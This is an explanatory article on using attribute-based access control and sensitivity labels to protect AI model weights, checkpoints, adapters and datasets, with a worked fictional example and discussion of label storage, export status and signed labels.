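# Attribute-based access control and sensitivity labels for AI model weights and training data

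## What attribute-based access control is and why model weights might need it

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) is a computer security method in which software decides each request for a file or service by comparing facts about the requester, the thing requested and the circumstances with a written policy. These facts, called attributes, include a person's clearance, a file's sensitivity level and the time of day. The weights of a trained model are unusually valuable files, and ABAC is one way for AI developers to control which people, programs and AI agents may read, copy, change or delete them.

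### What there is to protect

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. In a report on securing weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) described them as the culmination of the computing power, data and algorithmic work that a developer puts into a model. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who wants to reproduce the weights must assemble all of those inputs again. A thief with a copy needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a copy can also expose some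 of the algorithmic innovations behind the model.

The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that anyone who holds an openly released model can trivially disable external protections such as content filters, and a thief could do the same. Safety training inside the weights is not much harder to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to remove such training.

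Two considerations weaken the case for guarding weights so closely. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the same attack works on closed models whose developers sell fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples) as a service, so securing the files doesn't block that route. However, a developer can close a customer's account but cannot recall a stolen file. The Singapore document also estimates that the best openly released models trail the leading closed ones by only several months, which limits how long a thief would benefit from a stolen model. Those months may still matter a great deal if the model has a dangerous ability that no open model yet has. RAND, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral, counted at least one and arguably two irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time.

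Finished weights are only one of the artifacts that model development leaves in storage.

- Checkpoints are saved copies of the weights from points during training. A late checkpoint is worth about as much to a thief as the finished model, and one from before safety training has no refusals to remove. Training jobs write checkpoints automatically, so a careless engineer can easily leave one in a folder that the whole company can read, or delete the only good copy from a run that took weeks.
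- Optimizer state is the working memory of the training algorithm, typically two extra numbers for every weight. Alone it is of little use. With its checkpoint, it lets a thief carry on training from the point where the developer stopped.
- Adapters are small sets of additional weights that alter a larger model's behaviour. They do nothing without the base model. But if a safety team builds an adapter that removes refusals for a test, anyone who holds both files has an unguarded model.
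- Training data often comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so, as RAND observes, the developer has less exclusive control over it. Private additions such as users' conversations are more sensitive. Permission to write can matter more here than permission to read. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the removal of harmful data before training among the available safeguards, and an insider who can edit the dataset can put that data back.
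- Evaluation sets are the questions with which a developer tests a model. If someone copies them into the training data, the test scores lose their meaning. A test of knowledge about weapons may also contain answers worth stealing.

Insider threats are a current concern. In October 2026, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room to capture conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Researchers told DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. The charge is an allegation, and file controls would not have protected spoken conversations. Still, the case is relevant to an assumption behind many security systems, that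 anyone with a valid login can be trusted.

### Lists, roles and attributes

Authentication checks that a requester may use the identity they present, for instance with a password and a hardware key. Authorization is the separate decision to permit or refuse what the requester wants to do. A dishonest employee with valid credentials passes authentication, so protection against that employee depends on authorization. ABAC is a method of authorization, as are the two older methods it developed from.

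A fictional AI developer sorts its artifacts into four levels: 0 for public, 1 for internal, 2 for restricted and 3 for highly restricted. It runs two projects, Heron and Kite. One checkpoint is labeled "level 2, Heron". Ana, a researcher on Heron, has clearance 2, which means the developer has approved her for artifacts up to level 2. She wants to read the checkpoint.

With an access control list, the checkpoint's owner lists who may use it and what each person may do. When Ana requests access, the system checks whether her name is on the list. The standard account of these methods is *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, Special Publication 800-162 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In it, Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) stress that the owner makes the real decision before any request, by considering who Ana is,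 what the file is and what the rules require, and then adding her name. Her entry stays on the list even after the reasons for it no longer apply. If Ana moves to Kite, someone has to remember to remove her from every Heron list, and where nobody does, employees accumulate permissions over the years.

In role-based access control (RBAC), which David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn set out in a 1992 paper, an administrator defines a role such as "Heron researcher", attaches permissions to it, and assigns people to it. When Ana moves, the administrator changes one assignment. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010) explain in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* that the method assumes a job's permissions change slowly while people come and go quickly. RBAC works well where that assumption holds, and an auditor can read each person's permissions directly from their roles, which ABAC does not allow.

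An ABAC system makes the access decision at the time of each request. Hu and colleagues define ABAC as a method in which the system grants or denies a subject's request to perform an operation on an object based on the attributes assigned to the subject and object, the environment conditions, and policies written in terms of those attributes and conditions.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
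| Subject | The person or program that makes the request | Ana, or a training job |
| Object | The thing to which the subject requests access | The Heron checkpoint |
| Operation | What the subject wants to do to the object | Read, copy, change, delete |
| Attribute | A name-value pair that describes a subject, an object or the circumstances | clearance = 2; project = Heron |
| Environment condition | A fact about the circumstances that belongs to neither subject nor object | The time; the current threat level |
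| Policy | The rules that turn these values into a decision | "Clearance must be at least the object's level" |

Two details of the definition matter for AI developers. First, the subject does not have to be human: the NIST guide allows for a "non-person entity" such as an autonomous service, though it says every such entity acts on behalf of a person or organisation with the authority for the operation. Second, the system does not strictly need to know who the subject is, since a rule can use clearance and project alone. Hu and colleagues warn that an organisation loses accountability if it never identifies the subject, and that it should still record which user was behind each request.

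Hu and colleagues describe lists and roles as "in some ways special cases of ABAC". A list tests a single attribute, identity, and RBAC tests a single attribute, role. In Kuhn and colleagues' notation, a list maps a user directly to permissions (U → perm), RBAC maps a user to a role and the role to permissions (U → R → perm), and basic ABAC maps any set of attributes to permissions (A₁, …, Aₙ → perm). ABAC adds policies that can combine many attributes with "and", "or" and "not", and can compare an attribute of the subject with an attribute of the object. A developer that adopts ABAC can therefore keep its roles by treating "role" as one more attribute.

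### Role explosion

The trouble with a single attribute shows up in arithmetic. Suppose the developer grows to 20 projects, keeps its four levels, and wants to control three operations separately: read, change and delete. If access depends on all three factors, RBAC needs a role for each combination ("Heron, level 2, read" and so on):

20 projects × 4 levels × 3 operations = 240 roles.

This is the maximum, since reading public artifacts, for example, needs no role, which removes 20. But each new project adds up to 12 roles, and another yes-or-no condition, such as whether the request comes from a company-managed laptop, doubles the maximum to 480. Practitioners call this growth "role explosion", and Kuhn and colleagues write that it can produce thousands of roles in large organisations.

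With attributes, one rule covers all 240 combinations: permit the operation if the subject works on the object's project, has a clearance at least as high as the object's level, and has approval for that operation. The developer maintains 20 project names, 4 levels and 3 operations, for a total of 27 values. A new project adds one value but doesn't change the rule, because the rule compares the subject's project with the object's and doesn't list projects such as "Heron" or "Kite" by name.

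That saving has limits. Suppose Ana may read and change Heron artifacts but only read Kite's. If her record lists two projects and two operations, the single rule also lets her change Kite's artifacts, a mistake that separate roles would have prevented. The developer can fix this by recording her approvals separately for each project, but that moves some of the complexity from the roles into the attributes. The number of rules can also grow quickly, because n yes-or-no attributes have 2ⁿ possible combinations. Kuhn and colleagues note that in the worst case ABAC needs a rule for each combination, just as RBAC needs a role for each.

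They propose combining roles and rules. Suppose that four of ten such attributes are stable, like a person's position, and six change, like the time of day. Either method alone could need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 roles or rules. If roles handle the stable attributes and rules handle the changeable ones, the organisation needs at most 2⁴ = 16 roles and 2⁶ = 64 rules. In one version of the scheme, rules can only remove permissions that a role has granted, so an auditor can still see the most that any person could do by looking at the roles. That upper limit is useful to a developer worried about who could reach its weights.

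### The price: dependence on the attributes

The one rule that replaces 240 roles grants the right access only when the attributes it compares are correct. If a training job labels the Heron checkpoint level 1 by mistake, every Heron researcher with clearance 1 can read it, even though the system applied its policy correctly. If Ana leaves Heron and nobody updates her record, she keeps her access, just as she would have on an old list, but one correction to her record now takes effect everywhere.

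Someone who can lower a checkpoint's level or raise their own clearance can also gain access without breaking the rule. Hu and colleagues therefore require that subjects cannot alter object attributes to influence a decision, and that only security authorities can set clearances. In their comparison, an access control list requires an organisation to trust mainly the object's owner, while ABAC requires it to trust everyone who issues attributes or writes policy. A failure by any of them can expose a file.

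It is also harder to see in advance what an ABAC policy permits. NIST describes ABAC as "easy to set up but complex to manage" on its page about role-based control. According to Kuhn and colleagues, RBAC can require months of work on the role structure but then makes permissions easy to review, while ABAC is easier to set up but makes permissions harder to review.

### Where the method came from

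Access decisions were based on attributes long before the term ABAC existed. In the 1960s and 1970s the US Department of Defense began to distinguish discretionary access control, in which a file's owner decides who may use it, from mandatory access control, in which a central policy decides and the owner cannot override it. The military form of mandatory access control compares two attributes, the reader's clearance and the document's classification. Access control lists spread as computer networks grew, and role-based access control followed in the 1990s. According to Route Fifty (2013), ABAC first appeared in outline in 2003, in the Extensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML), a standard language for access policies from the industry consortium OASIS. In November 2009 the US government's council of chief information officers published a roadmap that steered federal agencies towards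 decisions based on attributes, and the second version, in December 2011, recommended ABAC by name. By then, software vendors had spent years adding ABAC features to their products without agreeing on what ABAC was. As a result, according to NIST (2014), buyers could not accurately assess its benefits and challenges. NIST released a draft definition in 2013 and discussed it that July at a workshop where 13 vendors demonstrated products and research, according to NIST's *Attribute Based Access Control ABAC* page. It published the final guide in January 2014 and last updated it in August 2019.

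The federal agencies wanted ABAC mainly to share more. An agency could open a file to qualified people in other agencies without knowing their names, because anyone with the right attributes satisfied the rule. An AI developer mostly wants to restrict access, but it can also use rules that don't name individuals. When a training job writes a new checkpoint, the policy covers it as soon as it has a label, and no owner has to list who may access it.

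Whether ABAC is worth the expense depends on the artifact. Hu and colleagues caution that its cost may exceed its benefits in the long run, and recommend it for settings where subjects and objects have many attributes and the relations between them are complex. The finished weights of a single model may not fit that description. A developer can keep them in one place, and RAND observes that most uses of weights do not require flexible permission to read the whole file. If only a few services load the weights, a short list of those services is easier to check than an attribute-based policy. The case for ABAC is stronger for the checkpoints, adapters and datasets produced alongside the finished model, which are too numerous and change too often to maintain an access list for each.

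## What a sensitivity label on a model artifact records

The label "level 2, Heron" on the checkpoint in the running example is shorthand for a longer record. A full sensitivity label has an ordered level, a set of projects, and flags for handling rules that neither a level nor a project can express. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend much the same contents for labels on files holding research secrets: sensitivity, handling rules and compartment (a body of information that only a listed group of people may see). The parts should be in separate fields because software has to test each one differently.

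### Levels, projects and flags

A level indicates how much harm a leak would do. Levels are ordered, so someone the developer trusts with level 3 artifacts can normally be trusted with level 1 artifacts too, and a single "at least as high" comparison works for any pair of levels.

Projects have no order, so the software has to check whether Heron is in the list of Ana's projects. If an engineer instead stored Heron as 1 and Kite as 2 and reused the "at least" comparison, everyone on Kite could read everything that belongs to Heron.

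A label that names two projects is ambiguous, because it could require membership of both or of either. If an engineer merges a Heron model with a Kite model, the result could reveal the work of both teams, so a reader should belong to both. For a dataset that the two teams share, membership of either should be enough. The label "Heron, Kite" looks the same in both cases, so the developer has to choose one meaning and use it consistently. An empty list can also cause mistakes. If readers must belong to every listed project, everyone passes the test because there is no project they lack, but if any listed project is enough, nobody passes.

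With the "all projects" reading, a label with level L₁ and project set P₁ is at least as restrictive as one with L₂ and P₂ exactly when

L₁ ≥ L₂ and P₁ ⊇ P₂,

where ⊇ means "contains every member of". Some pairs have no ranking under this rule. "Level 3, Heron" and "level 2, Kite" each admit people whom the other keeps out. Mathematicians call this a partial order, and it is the reason that a developer can't flatten the whole label into one number. Two projects and four levels already allow 4 × 2² = 16 different labels, and 20 projects allow about four million.

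Handling flags cover everything else. A personal-data flag might limit a dataset to staff with privacy training and set a deletion date. A licence flag might rule out commercial use even of a dataset that anyone can download, so a level 0 artifact can still have restrictions. An export flag records whether the law limits who may receive the file. Each flag needs a "not checked" value as well as yes and no. Otherwise a dataset that nobody has examined for personal data looks the same as one that a privacy team has cleared.

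### What fixes the level

Several criteria could reasonably determine a checkpoint's level. The fictional developer gives each artifact the highest level it would receive under any one criterion. Averaging the levels would be a mistake, because a model that can help someone build a weapon could then get a lower level just for having no commercial value, even though it would be equally dangerous.

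The most important criterion is the model's dangerous abilities. Developers test for abilities such as breaking into computer networks or giving useful help with biological weapons. The results are only a lower bound on what the model can do. A model that refuses to answer will score low even if it has the ability being tested. A thief can easily remove refusals, so the sensitivity level should depend on tests of a version without them. The same file may also score higher next year if testers use better prompts or some further training.

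Several leading developers publish safety frameworks in which they commit to stronger security once a model passes a given threshold of ability. Such a commitment should set a minimum level for the label, which no project lead can lower for convenience. The developer first has to write down which security level corresponds to which label level, because a framework's security levels usually describe how capable an attacker the defences should withstand, while label levels describe how bad a leak would be.

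A checkpoint saved 5% of the way through a training run is usually a much weaker model than the finished one, so a lower sensitivity level may be right for it. How much lower is less clear, because a thief who also had the optimizer state could continue the run, though only by paying for the other 95% of the computing. A long series of early checkpoints also shows how the model learned, which may reveal something about the training method.

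Safety training also affects which label a checkpoint should have. If the developer releases Heron's finished weights for anyone to download, that file drops to level 0. The checkpoint from just before refusal training shouldn't automatically drop too, because the developer presumably based the release on tests of the version that refuses, and the earlier checkpoint will answer dangerous questions with no effort from the user.

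A separate label for the model without refusals keeps it away from the many employees and AI agents that don't need it and would never go to the trouble of making one. For a competent thief, the two files seem nearly equivalent, because refusals are so easy to remove. This is also an argument against releasing any model whose safety depends on its refusals. If the developer instead offers the finished model only as an online service, the public can use it but the file stays at level 2 or 3.

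Commercial value also matters, and it declines over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "shelf life" for how long a research insight stays valuable before the field overtakes it or someone else discovers it independently. Weights have a similar shelf life. If openly released models catch up within months, a checkpoint that needed level 2 for commercial reasons in January may need only level 1 by December, and a review date on the label prompts someone to check. Danger doesn't decline on the same schedule, because a model that could help with a biological weapon in January can still do so in December.

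### Files that need labels of their own

Giving every file in a training run the same label mislabels some of them.

Optimizer state is about as sensitive as its checkpoint when the two are stored together. When stored separately, it is unusual in that people almost never need to read it. A flag that allows only training jobs to read it inconveniences researchers very little and denies a thief the easiest way to continue the run.

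An adapter's level should depend on what it does when combined with its base model. For example, an adapter might remove refusals from a level 2 model that has a dangerous ability. A rule based on size or training cost would put the adapter at level 1, but the developer may want it at level 3 so that a researcher with clearance 2 can access the base model but not the adapter.

Evaluation answers need a flag that forbids their use in training, whatever the requester's clearance. A high sensitivity level is not enough to keep them out of the training data, because the training job may well have a high clearance too. If the answers include working details about weapons, they need a high level as well.

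### Two published schemes

The closest published model for such a label is the "formal sensitivity classification" that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include among their measures against criminal syndicates and insiders. The organisation adopts a written policy and labels each research insight and the documents about it according to the competitive impact and security risk of disclosure. The example levels are "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted", which match the fictional developer's levels 1 to 3. The label guides which compartment the material goes into, who must approve access, and whether extra protections such as special storage or logging apply.

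The RAND scheme covers algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design know-how, and expressly excludes model weights and raw datasets. Its structure can be applied to weights fairly easily, but its criteria fit less well because they concern only disclosure, and a developer also has to guard against someone altering a dataset or deleting a checkpoint. The scheme also leaves each organisation to decide what counts as restricted, so a developer that adopts the three names still has to write nearly all of the criteria.

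Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend giving each compartment a codeword that doesn't describe its contents, and treating the list that explains the codewords as sensitive. This applies directly to model artifacts. Many people and programs can see a file's label without being able to open the file, and "level 3, Heron" reveals less to them than "level 3, virus design tests".

Other guidance is less detailed. RAND's list of baseline security controls for AI systems includes restricting access to sensitive data by clearance level but does not define any levels.

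US government practice starts from a different place. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) tells system owners to consider three kinds of harm separately: loss of confidentiality (the wrong people see the information), loss of integrity (someone alters it) and loss of availability (the right people can't get it). The guide relies on a federal standard, FIPS 199, that rates each harm as low, moderate or high. It applies the ratings to whole AI systems and not to single files, but the idea works for files too. The fictional developer might rate four of its artifacts like this:

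| Artifact | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered text from public websites | Low | High | Moderate |
| Openly released weights | Low | High | Low |
| Latest checkpoint of a run in progress | High | High | High |
| Last year's superseded checkpoint | Moderate | Low | Low |

A single level cannot set suitable limits on both reading and editing the filtered web text. The text is public, so a scheme based on disclosure puts it at level 0 or 1, and a careless policy might then let many people edit it. Someone who quietly restores the harmful documents that the filter removed can change what the next model learns. Using the highest of the three ratings as the level would protect the text from editing, but it would also stop people from reading material that is already on the web. A developer can either keep three ratings or, more simply, keep one level for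 reading and a separate rule for changing and deleting. The running example has a single level, based on disclosure.

### Export status

For most of 2025 and 2026, a US developer filling in the export flag would have found a rule on the books that nobody enforced. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which added a new export control on the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) described the new category, 4E091, as covering closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

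The AI Diffusion Rule formally ended on November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded the regulations behind it and confirmed that the government had never enforced the rule. The removal covers category 4E091, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so as of early December 2026 US export rules have no standing category for model weights. General export law, such as the bans on dealing with sanctioned parties, still needs a lawyer's attention.

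A developer would be unwise to delete the flag. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* notes that the restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and advises developers to consider internal controls based on nationality. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

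So one model's export status changed twice in 18 days, though the general rules on weights did not change. Its status may still be unsettled. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) reported in October that the Trump administration had not published its new framework for AI models, so it was unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

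A flag that restricts access by nationality should record more than yes or no. It should include the country whose law applies, the legal basis, and the date someone last checked. The flag has no effect unless the system has the requester's nationality, which Anthropic lacked for its customers in June.

### Who sets the level, and when it changes

An attribute authority is the body entitled to set a given attribute. A model artifact needs several. The project lead knows which project a checkpoint belongs to, lawyers know the licence terms and export status, and the evaluation team knows the test results. The security team should set the sensitivity level, because a project lead has an interest in keeping it low to get fewer refused requests and less waiting. The Department of Defense guide similarly has project and data owners define access policies and grant permissions, cybersecurity teams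 assess the protections, and a separate authorizing official decide whether to re-categorise a system.

Most checkpoints exist before anyone has tested them, so their first label can be based on a forecast. Before a run starts, the security team uses the model's size, its data and the test results of earlier models to estimate what the finished model will be able to do. The team adds a margin and sets a provisional level for everything the run produces. If the forecast comes close to a threshold, the run gets level 3. Tests during training then confirm the level or raise it. A model that turns out more capable than expected will have too low a label for its first weeks. Treating every untested checkpoint as level 3 would be more cautious, but Ana, with clearance 2, would then be unable to open files from her own project's training run, and her team would soon ask for a blanket exception.

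Wrongly raising a checkpoint to level 3 delays colleagues by a few days, but wrongly lowering it to level 1 may let a copy leave the company permanently. It therefore makes sense to let any project member raise a level at once, but to let only the security team lower it, with a second person's approval. A malicious insider could still raise levels to lock a whole team out of its work, so an emergency increase might lapse after three days unless the security team confirms it.

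Whether a change to the project list makes a label stricter depends on how the developer reads the list. Adding Kite to a label that lists Heron narrows access if readers must belong to every listed project, but widens it if belonging to one is enough. A developer that uses the second reading has to control additions to the list as carefully as reductions in sensitivity level.

Several events should lead to a review:

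- a new capability result, or a better way of testing for an old one;
- the release of the model, or of a rival open model with the same abilities;
- a legal order such as the one in June 2026;
- the theft or leak of a related file;
- the gathering of many files in one place.

The Department of Defense guide recommends that data security plans address the risks of aggregation, which arise when pieces of information reveal more together than separately. For example, two hundred early checkpoints labeled level 1, stored with the run's configuration files, might together reveal enough about how to train the model to warrant level 2. The guide also recommends reviewing a system's category at least whenever the system comes up for re-authorization. For a developer whose models change every few months, reviewing only then would probably be too infrequent.

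A new level affects only later requests. If Ana's colleague downloaded the checkpoint while it was at level 1, raising it to level 2 does not restrict the copy on the colleague's machine unless the system also controls that copy.

### How often people get labels wrong

All of this depends on people assigning levels reliably. The studies below give good reason to doubt that they can, although the studies tested other kinds of labels and none tested labels on model artifacts.

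*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) offers the nearest comparison. A language model labeled synthetic workplace tasks as low, medium or high sensitivity, and its labels matched human labels on 60% of a sample of 60 tasks. Random choice among three equally common tiers would give 33%. The researchers judged the tiers too subjective and dropped them from their measurements. When they reviewed the 24 disagreements, they sided with the human in 17 and the model in 6, and called one ambiguous. Even if every label on which the two agreed was correct, the human was right about 88% of the time and the model 70%. Even the human's error rate of about 12% would be high for files worth stealing, but the sample is small, and a mismatch between a person and a model isn't the same as one between two security officers.

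People agree much more on a narrower question. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), three annotators with security experience decided whether an action was permitted or forbidden in each of 200 situations. They worked separately with the same written guideline, policy and evidence, and all three agreed in 186 cases. Their Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91. The guideline alone doesn't explain the difference, because choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among three and the annotators had the relevant policy in front of them. Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness. After discussing the 14 split cases, the annotators overturned the majority answer in three.

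Even so, the contrast suggests that a developer can ask staff only factual questions about a checkpoint and use a written rule to turn the answers into a sensitivity level. Staff can look up whether the checkpoint has had refusal training and whether any test passed the threshold in the framework. Asking them how sensitive it is invites the kind of disagreement that made the three tiers fail. The security team still has to use judgement to choose the thresholds, but it does so once and openly, rather than separately for each file. The drawback is that one wrong answer about a training run mislabels every checkpoint in it, although one correction also fixes them all.

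Evidence from software security supports keeping a record of who set each label. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026) examines the labels for the type of flaw described in each entry of a US vulnerability database. It found that 49.7% exactly matched the type that an AI system identified from the code. Most of the mismatches were defensible, because categories overlapped or a second label was reasonable, but roughly 19% of all the labels were mismatches that were not clearly defensible. These figures are rough, because the AI system was right only 85% of the time on a test set with known answers. Accuracy varied more with the organisation that assigned the label than with year, project, programming language or severity. Some later updates also replaced correct labels with wrong ones, which is a reason to keep the old value and the name of whoever changed it.

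*Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016) proposed training a system on past government messages to suggest a classification for each new one, which the sender could override. The accuracy of such a system is limited by how consistently officials labelled the messages it learns from, and the paper called for double-blind tests of how consistently they classify and declassify. An AI developer could run such a test with little effort by giving the same 50 artifacts to two reviewers who can't see each other's answers.

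Setting a label too high also causes harm. *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (2019) argues that over-classification reduces productivity, drives researchers away from projects, and puts data at greater risk because people work around the rules. The argument rests on experience rather than measurement, but it is plausible. If half of Heron's harmless files are at level 3, someone will set up a shared folder outside the system, and eventually a file that does belong at level 3 will end up in it.

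### The label on the Heron checkpoint

The example checkpoint comes from late in Heron's main training run, before refusal training. The security team forecast level 2 for the run, and tests of the checkpoint itself found nothing above the threshold at which the developer's framework requires level 3. The developer hasn't released the model, and a competitor would gain from having it. The full label looks like this:

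| Field | Value | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 (restricted) | Security team |
| Projects | Heron | Project lead |
| Personal data | None found | Privacy team |
| Licence limits | None | Lawyers |
| Export status | US: no category for weights; checked December 1, 2026 | Lawyers |
| Reasons for the level | No refusal training; unreleased; tests below threshold | Evaluation team |
| Next review | June 1, 2027, or on any new test result | Security team |

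Most access decisions will use only the level and the project, so "level 2, Heron" is a fair abbreviation. The reasons for the level matter when something changes. For example, if a better test in March shows that the checkpoint can break into well-defended networks, the security team can use them to find every other file whose level depended on the old result and raise them all to level 3 on the same day.

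## How labels are attached to files and carried over to copies and derived models

The label on the Heron checkpoint protects it only if the access system can find the label whenever someone requests the file. Researchers copy model artifacts, split them into smaller files, convert them to other formats and train new models from them, and any of these steps can produce a file or model without the label.

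### Five places to keep a label

Hu and colleagues note that an organisation can embed attributes in an object or keep them elsewhere, such as in a separate table. For a model artifact, there are five practical places to store them.

A label stored inside the file is the most portable kind. The widely used safetensors format for weights begins with a header that can hold free-text entries, so a label such as "level = 2" is included in every copy. But anyone who can write to the file can edit the label, and to raise the level, the security team has to rewrite the header of every copy, including forgotten ones.

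A model registry is a database of a company's models and their versions. If the registry looks files up by location, renaming a file separates it from its label. It is better to look files up by hash, a short fingerprint computed from their contents. Identical copies have the same hash and share one record, so the security team can raise the label on all of them by changing one entry. This also meets a requirement in the NIST guide that if two organisations hold the same object, an unauthorized person shouldn't be able to get it from the one with weaker restrictions. But changing a single unimportant byte gives a copy a new hash, which has no record in the registry.

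The other three places are tags in a storage service, tags in a computer's file system, and a signed manifest, a separate, digitally signed file that lists a model's files and their hashes. Large models are usually split into several files called shards, so the table includes splitting.

| Where the label is | Copying | Renaming | Splitting into shards | Exporting to another format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
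| Inside the file | Label stays | Label stays | Tool must write it into each shard | Converter must copy it |
| Registry, by hash | Label stays | Label stays | Shards need new records | Export needs a new record |
| Storage tag | May stay within the service; a download drops it | Depends on the service | Shards need new tags | Export needs a new tag |
| Filesystem tag | Depends on the command and the destination | Label stays | Shards need new tags | Export needs a new tag |
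| Signed manifest | A copy of the weights alone has no label | Check fails | Check fails | Check fails |

In all five cases, an export keeps its label only if the export program takes steps to preserve it. The fictional developer therefore keeps the authoritative label in a registry indexed by hash, and its sharding and export tools must register whatever they write. Storage and filesystem tags repeat the registry's label for software that can't query the registry. If a tag and the registry differ, the stricter label applies until someone finds out why. Otherwise, a person who can edit tags might gain access by lowering one.

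### Tags that the operating system enforces

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include filesystem tagging in the third of their five security levels. An organisation at this level stores sensitive data only in file systems that support security tags, which hold the label. The operating system can then use the tags to block writes to unauthorised folders, stop synchronisation with cloud storage that the organisation doesn't manage, and limit which programs may read or change a file.

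The measure was designed for research secrets, but it suits checkpoints well because careless copying is one of the most likely ways for a checkpoint to lose its label. If Ana tries to save the Heron checkpoint to a personal cloud folder, her computer blocks the transfer before the file leaves. The protection works only if every machine that handles the file keeps its tags and enforces them. On Linux, the `cp` command drops a file's extended attributes, where such tags are often kept, unless the user chooses to preserve them. A machine without the enforcement software ignores the tags.

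At the fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add tracking by the kernel, the core of the operating system. When a program reads a sensitive file, the kernel tags the resulting copies, exports and intermediate files, and blocks writes to unauthorized destinations unless there is a logged exemption. This would address the table's weakest column, since an exported file would get a tag even if the export program ignored labels. Kernel tracking is likely to work less well for training. A large run spreads over many machines, so the tags have to follow data across the network, and the kernel cannot distinguish a new checkpoint from a harmless progress log written by the same job.

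### Binding a label to a file with a signature

A label in any of these places is only text, which someone with the right access can change. Hu and colleagues describe "cryptographic binding" as a way to detect such changes. For the Heron checkpoint it would work like this:

1. The labelling service writes out the attributes: level = 2, projects = Heron, and so on.
2. It computes a hash of each attribute.
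3. It signs the collection of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make a new one.
4. When Ana requests the checkpoint, the access system recomputes the hashes and checks the signature.
5. If the check fails, the system compares the individual hashes with the earlier ones to find out which attribute changed.

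If someone has edited the level from 2 to 1, step 4 fails and step 5 identifies the level as the altered field.

The list of attributes needs to include a hash of the weights. Otherwise the signature covers only the words "level 2, Heron", and an insider could take a validly signed level 1 label from a harmless file and put it on the checkpoint. If the security team raises the checkpoint from level 1 to level 2, an insider could also put back the old level 1 label, because its signature is still valid. A version number inside the signed label lets the access system reject the old label, provided the system gets the current number from somewhere the insider can't edit.

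Checking the weights requires computing their hash, which takes over eight minutes for a one-terabyte checkpoint at 2 gigabytes a second. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends hashing each file of a larger model separately. Several processors can then work in parallel, and users can check only the files they need. For extremely large models, the paper suggests hashing portions of files.

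A valid signature does not show that the label is correct. If the security team signs "level 1" by mistake, the signature is still valid. CoSAI's remedy for a false claim is to trust its signer less afterwards, which is reasonable for a company choosing among suppliers but does little for a developer whose weights have already leaked. A developer can at least check that the right party signed. Only the security team may set levels, so this check should reject a level signed by the project lead even if the signature is mathematically valid.

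### Whether existing formats have a sensitivity field

Signing is already normal practice for some published models. The main format is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a list of a model's files and their hashes, an optional section for custom annotations, and a signature over the whole list. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't require changing the model. NVIDIA uses OMS to sign every version of the models it hosts in its NGC Catalog. According to the documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1*, the software that creates these signatures, the signed statement pairs each file's path with its hash. Renaming or re-sharding a model's files therefore makes verification fail even when the weights are numerically the same.

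OMS has no sensitivity field. The annotations section could hold one, but Maruseac and colleagues described support for it as still to come. They also planned to add training data sources and "compliance attributes", which would be closer to a label. In the GitHub discussion *OMS model signature and other attestations*, project contributor ralphbean argues that other facts about a model belong in separate signed statements rather than an expanded signature, because people keep adding facts after release and each addition would otherwise risk invalidating the original signature.

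Separate statements suit sensitivity labels because several authorities set the fields. The lawyers can update the export status without asking the security team to sign the level again. However, someone can delete a separate statement without invalidating the model's own signature. To address this, ralphbean says users should write policies that require certain statements from certain signers. For a sensitivity label, the policy would refuse access if the security team's statement is missing.

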